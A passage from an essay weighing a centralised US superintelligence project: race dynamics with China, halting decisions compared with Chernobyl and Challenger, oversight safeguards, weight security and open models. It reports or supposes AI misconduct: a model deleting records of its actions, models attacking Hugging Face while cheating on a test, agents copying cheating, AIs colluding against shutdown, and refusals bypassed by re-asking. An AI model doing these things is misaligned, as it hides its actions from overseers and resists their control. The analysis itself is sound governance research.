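| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a shared race because it is so dangerous, and to racing alone because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Even with these values, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The values alone therefore don't justify restraint. They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that cooperation or deterrence can make a rival less likely to.

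In Katzke and Futerman's version, restraint is much easier to justify. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But this result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10 and a lone victory at only 2. Someone who thought that alignment was fairly easy, or that Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as extinction, would choose different numbers and might get a prisoner's dilemma again. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

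A government that acts sensibly in its own interest can still make extinction more likely. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will choose the 10% risk. Suppose, going beyond their example, that a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The risk of losing control would then be 10% if the United States built superintelligence, but only 2% (20% × 10%) if it held back.

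The comparison could instead favour an American project if China is almost certain to build a superintelligence and would be much less careful. If China had a 90% chance of building one and a 30% chance of then losing control of it, American restraint would leave a 27% risk. An American project with a 10% risk would be safer, provided it also stopped China from building its own. The case for a national project therefore depends heavily on what China would do without one.

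### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China's public statements and behaviour don't obviously suggest that it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from looser rules. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

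Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar argument in 2025. They observed that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing the weights of many frontier models. Their assessment is not fully independent of Rendall's, because they are two of Rendall's co-authors.

There is some evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese state policy and capital supported the spread of Chinese models. However, spreading models abroad is a different goal from reaching superintelligence first, and a government that wanted sole possession would have little reason to give the weights away. A secret programme is possible, but if Katzke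 and Futerman are right that such a project would be hard to hide, the lack of visible signs is some evidence against one.

Chinese companies could catch up with American ones even without a state plan to reach superintelligence, so the size of the lead matters whatever Beijing intends. Its intentions matter more for how it would respond to a merger. If China is already going as fast as it can, an American project would not provoke much extra effort, and the American lead might grow. If China isn't racing, it has plenty of room to speed up, and an American crash programme would give it a reason to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race could then be self-fulfilling. Aschenbrenner might reply that governments will come to take superintelligence seriously anyway, so American restraint would only delay the race. The delay would still be useful if people spent it working on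 alignment.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a project with a lead could also share what it learns about alignment with its rivals. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to do this. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American AI project could publish a method for detecting hidden goals. It would first have to make sure that the method didn't also help its rivals build more powerful systems. A project designed for secrecy might also be slow to publish anything.

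### Four scenarios and RAND's advice

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with three alternatives. In the "light-touch" scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention, much as they do now. In "threat of sabotage", countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In "off switch and halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and later use them.

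| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher based the ratings on their own judgement, not on a calculation. Both work at MIRI and regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so it is unsurprising that they give the best rating to the scenario in which nobody builds it.

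Barnett and Scher's comparison of the national project with the light-touch scenario is still useful. They think a single project would greatly reduce misuse by limiting who gets hold of dangerous AI, but they rate loss of control as high in both cases. They credit the project with being able to put safeguards in place centrally, and count an arms race among its drawbacks. But ratings this coarse could hide a large difference. Many people would call both an 80% and a 50% risk of losing control high, yet a project that reduced the risk from 80% to 50% would save a great many lives in expectation.

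RAND is less willing to choose one strategy. According to Clark, its superintelligence strategy describes seven options for the United States. One of them, "dominance", resembles Aschenbrenner's plan, since the United States would lead AI development and suppress everyone else's. RAND considers an option like this sensible only if the United States can gain and keep a decisive advantage. If dangerous AI is close, RAND favours strategies that gain time and build defences. If people and superintelligent systems could never coexist stably, the case for restraining development is stronger. Since nobody knows which of these conditions holds, RAND advises the government to develop tools for monitoring AI at home and abroad, prepare emergency plans, and modernise its security institutions before committing to a strategy.

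Another RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), offers similar advice. It recommends that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. Resilience seems more useful against a hostile rival or an economic shock than against a misaligned superintelligence, which might leave nobody alive to recover.

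A government that merged AI companies early would find it hard to recreate competing ones after combining their staff, chips and secrets. That is a reason to wait, but waiting also closes off options. Clark thinks present American policy puts all its effort into speeding up AI development and none into ways to slow it down. If that continues, the United States could reach dangerous AI before anyone has built the tools to verify an agreement with China.

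## Whether a project without close rivals would stop in time

Even a project with a long lead and the tools to slow down needs somebody to decide to stop. A person who notices a warning must pass it to someone with the authority to halt the work, and that person must think the danger justifies a halt. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how an American national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

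The people who first notice a problem can rarely stop the project themselves. An engineer who reports that a model has been hiding some of its actions may lose a few months' work and the goodwill of some colleagues. The team's manager may miss a deadline. The director may have to tell the president that a promised system will be late, and the president may lose votes over the delay. So the people with the most power to stop the project often have the most to lose by stopping it, and they usually have the least direct contact with the evidence. Merging the companies removes the fear that another American company will get ahead, but it doesn't prevent most of these losses.

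### Leaders who would have to keep saying no

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the head of a shared AI institute would be an official who thinks approving research is part of the job. To stay safe, this person might have to refuse every one of thousands of proposals over several decades, while scientists promised enormous wealth and a cure for cancer. The argument applies at least as well to a national project, whose leaders would also want to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

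Yudkowsky and Soares support this prediction with two disasters from 1986. They write that the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant went ahead with a dangerous test because they had already aborted it three times, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays because a fourth would have been awkward. They suggest that three delays seem to be the most people can tolerate. They expect that if an AI project's safety test failed three times, its leaders would go ahead at the fourth attempt.

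### The Chernobyl test

Yudkowsky and Soares cite *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it gives a different history from theirs. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could keep the reactor's cooling pumps running. They carried out tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985 rather than aborting them. The first test showed that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, so they modified the equipment and tried again. On 25 April 1986 the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked the plant to postpone the latest test, and the operators resumed their preparations that night.

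The operators had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts, but the reactor's power fell to 30 and they could raise it only to 200. They should have abandoned the test then, but in the reviewers' words they "did not stop and think", and they changed the procedure on the spot. They had also pulled almost all the control rods out of the core. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite sections probably made the reaction surge before the rest of each rod could slow it.

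Engineers at another Soviet plant had discovered this flaw in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production. In their conclusions, the IAEA reviewers blamed the reactor's design, poor communication, weak regulation and the operators' bad judgement, but did not list embarrassment as a cause.

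Chernobyl therefore supports the general claim that people carry on when they should stop, but it doesn't support the story about a fourth attempt. It also shows that a way of stopping can fail when people finally use it. An AI project that had never practised shutting down a model, all its copies and the research that depended on them could likewise find that its shutdown procedure didn't work.

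### The Challenger launch

Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the record on Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counted three postponements and one cancelled attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares count three delays because they leave out a change of date made in December, as their notes acknowledge. The last delay came on 27 January, with the crew already strapped in. A faulty hatch handle held up the countdown, crosswinds then rose above a written limit, and the managers called off the launch. NASA could still stop one day before the disaster, and because the limit was written down, nobody needed to win an argument about the wind.

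Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that rubber seals called O-rings would not work properly in the cold. That evening Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F (−3°C). NASA managers challenged the advice, and two Thiokol engineers remembered one manager saying he was "appalled" by it. Thiokol's staff then talked privately for about half an hour, during which a senior executive asked the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The company reversed its advice. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer.

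The NASA managers who had heard the engineers' warning did not pass it on to the officials in charge of the launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known. He also did not know that another manager had formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, then waived the restriction six times in a row. The commission also criticised how NASA handled ice on the launch pad, although the ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that launching was safe, but NASA seemed to want proof that it was unsafe.

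The pressure on Thiokol came from its customer, NASA, and did not depend on another company being about to overtake it. A centralised AI project would also have contractors, and it would be their only customer for this kind of work.

### What two disasters can prove

Two disasters cannot show how often people ignore warnings. Investigators write reports about programmes that should have stopped and didn't, but when a programme stops in time, there is no disaster to investigate and often no proof that it was in danger.

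Governments sometimes end large programmes. In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons programme, which had run since the Second World War. Germany had mostly abandoned its attempt to build an atomic bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But neither government stopped because its scientists feared losing control of a weapon it badly wanted. Biological weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear ones, so Nixon gave up little. The Soviet Union secretly went on developing them. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's six-week delay are closer to the decision a superintelligence project would face, although neither company gave up its goal.

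Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on people always pressing on. Suppose a project has to make 100 decisions about whether to continue, and makes each one correctly 99% of the time. If the decisions are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting them all right. Real decisions are not independent, and many mistakes would do no lasting harm. Still, a project that repeatedly goes to the limit of what it can control must decide correctly far more reliably than one that stops well short of it.

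### The Manhattan Project

Manhattan Project scientists had to consider both a possible global catastrophe and the disappearance of the rival they had set out to beat. Ord (2022) suggests in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that this history may be useful to people developing AI, because scientists in several countries knew in advance that the bomb could have tremendous consequences.

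The possible catastrophe was that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this. For the air to burn, nitrogen nuclei in a heated region would have to release energy faster than the region lost it as radiation. The physicists who calculated the two rates chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as counting every close collision between nuclei as a reaction. They still found that the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature.

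Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later confirmed in an interview that he had been completely certain by the time of the first test. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay that quotes the interview, defends the physicists for checking the calculations together. It also mentions the objection by Ord and others that the test was still reckless because the calculations might have contained a mistake. The objection is reasonable, since even after the war the physicists thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1954 American scientists made a serious mistake about a different bomb, Castle Bravo, which exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force.

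Researchers on an AI project could likewise look for the worst outcome before each major step, make pessimistic assumptions, and check one another's work. But they have no equation for a superintelligence's goals, and an AI, unlike nitrogen, may behave differently when it is being tested. The episode also reveals little about whether the Manhattan Project would have stopped, since the calculations supported continuing. Nobody knows what its leaders would have done if the calculations had shown only that disaster was unlikely.

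The race with Germany is a less reassuring example. For years the Americans hurried to build the bomb first, not knowing that Germany had largely given up. *Are you really in a race?* draws from this, as one lesson for AI, that good information about whether a race exists is very valuable. But by late 1944 Allied investigators had evidence that Germany had no bomb, and although the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, nearly all his colleagues stayed. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place about ten weeks later.

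By then the project had another purpose, because the United States was still at war with Japan. Many scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan, but few asked the government to stop building it. They also had little power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the committee advising the president heard from a panel of only four physicists, who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. A national AI project might likewise find new reasons to continue if China turned out to be far behind. By that time it would have thousands of employees, expensive data centres, and politicians who had promised results.

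Unlike the atomic bomb, which gave the United States a weapon it could control, a misaligned superintelligence would kill the project's leaders along with everyone else. They would therefore have a strong personal reason to stop if they believed a warning that their AI was misaligned.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, then designed safeguards for a US government project. Many of these safeguards would help with the kinds of failure that led to the Challenger disaster.

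Technical teams would report to the project's leaders regularly, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever they increased computing power by a set factor (adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Teams would have to report well before a model reached the threshold for a halt, so that the leaders had time to prepare.

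Under Hastings-Woodhouse's arrangement, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to one designated colleague. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so that the model could not manipulate them. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Gibbons warns against giving one person enormous responsibility, as the United States does by letting the president alone order a nuclear launch. Hastings-Woodhouse's arrangement is safer in this respect, because one person could stop the work but could not approve the next step alone.

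That approval would have to come from a supermajority of a board. The technical teams would have to present a safety case before starting a training run, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it wider access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. If the teams could not make the case, even if only because nobody yet understood the model well enough, the project would go no further.

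Congress would make the board's decisions binding, and most of the board's members would be technical experts rather than military officers. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take their case to a small panel, and could remain anonymous by sending a representative. Internal auditors would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint. The table shows how each safeguard could fail.

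| Safeguard | Secrecy | Political pressure | Lack of outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting triggers | Outsiders cannot check that teams report honestly | Leaders may set the triggers too high | Nobody may know which abilities to list |
| Halt thresholds | Leaders can move a threshold without public notice | Managers may waive a threshold, as one did at NASA | Tests may miss the dangerous ability |
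| Safety cases | Independent researchers cannot look for errors | The board may accept a weak case to avoid delay | Few people can judge the argument |
| Binding board | Congress may not learn that leaders ignored a decision | The president may choose loyal members | Members may come from the project they oversee |
| Protected dissent | Staff cannot legally take classified concerns to the press | Staff may still fear for their careers | The panel may share the project's assumptions |
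| Internal audit | Congress may receive a heavily redacted report | The president may dismiss the auditor | Few people know both AI and auditing |

Hastings-Woodhouse recognises several of these problems. Most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and a national project might hire many of those who had. Lawyers have not yet tested whether whistleblower laws protect people who use official dissent channels. The laws for contractors cover only a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove from a few strange results. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

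Political pressure may be the hardest problem, because the president would control so many appointments. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general as the auditor, but President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A board created by an act of Congress would be harder to remove, unless the president could replace its members at will.

The requirement for a safety case seems the most valuable safeguard, because the project stops unless somebody can justify continuing. Leaders would also have more reason to weaken it than any other safeguard. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that had founded the project to win a race might lower the standard instead of pausing.

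### An ambiguous warning

Suppose a national project is one year ahead of its nearest rival. Its newest model has passed every test, but in three of 2,000 long tasks it deleted records of what it had done. It may have picked up a harmless habit of tidying files, or it may be hiding something. The safety team asks for six months to find out. The president has promised voters new cancer treatments and rapid economic growth, and a pause would delay both.

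Suppose also that the leaders consider extinction 1,000 times as bad as a six-month delay. That ratio seems far too low, but they might weigh a delay heavily because it could lose them the next election. They should then consider the pause worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. The table compares three people who have seen the same evidence. All the numbers are invented.

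| Person | Chance the model is misaligned | Chance it then causes extinction if work continues | Chance that six months' work prevents this | Reduction in risk | Is the pause worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | 2% | 50% | 30% | 0.3 points | Yes |
| Director | 0.2% | 50% | 30% | 0.03 points | No |
| Pessimist about alignment | 2% | 50% | 5% | 0.05 points | No |

The director and the head of safety disagree about what the deletions mean, but more evidence might settle this. If the model deleted records only when it seemed to think that nobody was watching, the director should become much more worried. If it also deleted thousands of unimportant files, the head of safety might relax. The pessimist is as worried as the head of safety but doubts that anyone could fix the problem in six months, so for the pessimist the choice is whether to stop for good. Stopping would remove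 the 1% risk from this model, but the project would lose all the promised benefits, and the rival might build a similar model a year later.

The leaders would also need to know how reliable the estimate of their lead was. If the rival might be only three months behind, a six-month pause could let it finish first, so the leaders would have to compare its chances of building a safe system with their own. None of this would help if the safety team's warning reached them as a reassuring summary, as news of the O-ring problem reached the head of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center on the morning of the Challenger launch.

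Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the project could halt before anyone agreed on these numbers. The technical teams could hardly make a convincing safety case while the deletions remained unexplained, so the board should refuse to let the model proceed. If the leaders instead treated the warning as NASA treated the ice, the safety team would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Three odd results in 2,000 would not be enough proof, so the work would continue.

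If the project did pause and still had no explanation after six months, its leaders would face the same decision with half their lead gone. After a second inconclusive pause the rival would have caught up, and any further delay would depend on persuading the rival to stop as well.

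## Open release, theft and misuse

The number of rivals a project would have to persuade to stop depends partly on who can obtain strong models. Developers may publish a model's weights, thieves may steal them, and competitors may train their own models on its answers. A centralised project could restrict all three, which would help considerably against misuse but less against a misaligned superintelligence.

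### How closed weights limit misuse

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can monitor customers' requests, block those about nerve agents and ban the people who make them. It can also withdraw the model if the safeguards turn out to be weak. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model where nobody is watching, and can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Sometimes this training is unnecessary. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. An open release is also permanent, since a developer cannot delete other people's copies.

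Open models can already give attackers substantial help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October test of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. Researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

Limiting access helps because very few people want to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million would use a model to start a pandemic, a project with 1,000 users has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, even without vetting. If ten million people downloaded the model, about ten of them would use it that way.

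Some people would rather answer this danger with "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in protective technologies such as vaccines and secure software. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. That is one reason they rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high if companies carry on as they do now. But the lower risk comes from keeping the weights closed, which five competing companies could also do. A merger makes closure easier to enforce, since the government has only one developer to watch and no struggling competitor can publish its weights to win customers.

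### Closed weights don't restrain the system itself

These safeguards work against people who ask for something harmful, but a misaligned system can cause harm without being asked. Closed weights did not prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, because no outsider gave OpenAI's models their instructions.

Security can still help a little, because a network that stops a spy from copying the weights to an outside computer also makes it harder for the model to copy itself there. But a misaligned system could do great harm without copying itself anywhere, for instance by hiding flaws in code that other people use or by manipulating the staff. The project might also be relying on AI to run its security by the time it had a superintelligence.

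Closed weights also let a developer switch off every copy of a model it finds to be misaligned, as long as models are still weak enough for people to correct. If the weights were open, the developer could only warn people, and some would ignore the warning.

### More holders, more builders

Access affects misalignment mainly by changing who can build the next system. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that openness would make the last stage of a race closer. He mainly had in mind developers who publish their source code, algorithms and ideas as they work. Developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the frontier.

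Bostrom imagined a method of controlling an AI that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished. In a close race, a developer that stops to do this may lose its lead to a less careful one. A safe AI might also run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept the slower speed. Bostrom expected that in a large enough group of competitors, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

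Releasing a model's weights helps other developers more than publishing its algorithms does, because it gives them a finished system. A new developer can train it further or use its answers as training data. Once open models can do AI research well, a group with chips but few scientists could run hundreds of copies as researchers.

Still, most people who download a model will never build a stronger one, because they can't afford enough computing power. Bostrom pointed out that openness makes computing power relatively more important, which favours governments and large companies. But he thought openness would give small groups a better chance of reaching superintelligence first if the last step were one clever idea and enough chips were already available.

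Extra builders also make a pause harder to agree on. If each builder independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five builders and 12% with twenty.

### Repeated chances to fail

Every additional builder is also another chance to get alignment wrong. If each of *n* builders independently has a probability *p* of making a deadly system, they all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them makes a deadly system is therefore:

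P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of a deadly system, per builder | 1 builder | 5 builders | 20 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, independent | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10%, independent | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 95%, independent | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10%, entirely from a shared flaw | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10%, about half from a shared flaw | 10% | 28% | 68% |

The number of builders hardly matters if *p* is close to 1, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and doesn't matter at all if the whole danger comes from a flaw in a training method that every builder uses. In the 2026 tests, models from different companies failed in similar ways but at very different rates, which suggests that their flaws are neither fully shared nor fully independent. If so, fewer builders would mean considerably less risk.

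A national project would remove only some of the builders. With five American and three Chinese builders, each with an independent *p* of 10%, the risk is 57%. If the Americans merged, four builders would remain and the risk would be 34%. But the number of attempts matters more than the number of builders. A lone project that built a stronger system every year for twenty years could run as many risks as twenty companies that each built one, unless it learned enough from each system to make the next one safer.

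The formula also assumes that an aligned superintelligence built early would not reduce the risk from later systems. But it might find flaws in those systems, defend computer networks against them, or help governments shut down dangerous projects. If it prevented every later disaster, only the first builder's *p* would matter, and the risk would be 10% even with twenty builders. If it prevented nine in ten, the risk would be about 14% with five builders and 26% with twenty.

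The possibility that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from misaligned ones built later strengthens the case for making sure the first builder is careful. In a close race, the first to finish may be the one that took the fewest precautions. The protection would also have to work quickly, because if a second builder were one month behind, the aligned system would have only a month to prepare. Somebody would also have to let that system, or the people in charge of it, police everyone else's research, and a would-be dictator would want the same power.

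### Whether one project could keep its secrets

A project that intends to remain the only builder must prevent theft of its model weights. Their security is usually measured on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack an AI developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the RAND work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for the top level, at which a developer could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

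America's leading companies are well short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Experts want more government oversight and more investment in security, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

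In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider whether merging AI companies into one project would improve security. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them than any single company, and probably the best protection the state can offer. But foreign governments might start attacking it earlier, before its defences were ready. If the project grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. Without a merger, the government could still provide or require strong security at several companies, and better technology might make such security cheaper for all of them.

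If five companies held equally good models and each had an independent 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 67%. A merged project would be safer even if it attracted enough extra attacks to double its own risk to 40%. However, if one company's model were far better than the others, a thief would want only that one, and a merger might make its theft more likely.

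Hadshar and Davidson find the overall effect unclear. They think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive than anyone else. For misalignment, theft by China matters most, because a Chinese project with stolen weights could quickly become a close rival, whereas a gang that steals a model to run scams is unlikely to build a superintelligence. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that they are not security experts, and that a centralised project might be the only kind that is secure enough.

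RAND has extended its scale from weights to the ideas behind algorithmic progress, and identified 44 ways to attack them. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread over many people and places, although RAND thinks developers can reduce the risk substantially. A merger would bring five companies' best ideas together, so a single spy or departing employee might take more than before. The project could tell each team only what it needed to know, but safety researchers often need to see several teams' work to notice that something is wrong.

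Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in, by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six firms based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A project could prevent distillation by not letting outsiders use its models, but then it would earn nothing from them, and the public wouldn't benefit from them or learn much about how they behave.

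### What outsiders can find

Secrecy hinders alignment work, because outsiders notice mistakes that a project's own staff miss or prefer not to report. Some research also requires a model's weights. With them, a university group can give a model a hidden goal and then check whether a new detection method finds it, whereas with a closed model it can study only the answers. AISI warns about open release but counts this kind of research among the benefits, and says that its own Model Transparency team does some of it.

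Bostrom recommended partial openness. Developers would share their safety techniques and goals, and let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise their plans, but would not publish the methods that make AI more capable. He doubted that general openness would favour safety. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. A national project could follow his advice by admitting vetted outsiders, much as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do. Researchers elsewhere could do a lot with older open models, but they would miss any fault that appeared only in the most advanced ones.

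American policy does not currently restrict open release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated banning open weights over the summer and decided against it. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that certain closed models, but apparently no open ones, were reviewed for cyber risk under the White House's voluntary framework.

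### Whether AIs would restrain one another

Elon Musk gave a different reason for openness when he helped to found OpenAI in 2015. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, he said that if everyone had AI, no small group could have "AI superpower". Musk was worried about people misusing AI, but the same idea might apply to misalignment. If many AIs had similar abilities, the others could stop one that turned against people.

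In July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the defence as successful but hard work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

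OpenAI's models, which were trying to cheat on a test, had nothing to offer GLM-5.2 for its help. Several misaligned superintelligences might have good reason to help one another, since people could threaten to switch any of them off. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the AIs could agree to remove that threat and divide the world's computers between them. Bostrom compared such AIs to early humans, whose competition with each other did little for other human-like species.

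Such a conspiracy could fail because each system would have to trust the others to keep the bargain, and people could reward any system that exposed it. In Vaid's study of current agents, most copied a teammate's cheating, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check that made the cheating possible. Neither result is strong evidence of how systems that could outwit the people offering the reward would behave.

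This defence works better if systems fail independently, but that also makes it more likely that at least one will be deadly. With twenty builders and an independent *p* of 10%, at least one system will probably be deadly, but on average eighteen will be aligned and could fight it. With a shared flaw, there is a 90% chance that none is deadly and a 10% chance that all twenty are, leaving no aligned system to fight them. Bostrom noted that openness could make a shared flaw more likely, because developers would reuse the same code.

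Even eighteen aligned systems might lose to one misaligned system if attacking is much easier than defending. The misaligned system could release an engineered microbe that kills people before the others have a remedy. Bostrom also doubted that a balance of power between AIs would last. He compared people in such a world to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sided with a stronger state in the hope of staying safe.

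If several AIs would restrain one another, a centralised project might be better at arranging this than competing companies would be. Bostrom suggested that a single developer could keep its AIs evenly matched. It could also train them by different methods and have them monitor one another, although AIs from one developer would probably still share more faults than AIs from many.

### How long a closed project would have a monopoly

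A closed project would have a monopoly on a given level of capability only until someone else reached it, and open models are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a closed model had first reached the best open models' scores on a general index. The leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, since the lag grows daily until a better open model appears.

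Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. The estimate rises to six months if an open model must outscore the closed one, rather than come close enough that chance could explain the difference. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) covers only hacking. The longest estimate here comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

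| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

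The shorter estimates of the lag are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. Companies may also have stronger models they haven't released. But AISI found that open models lagged by six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap in that field has narrowed.

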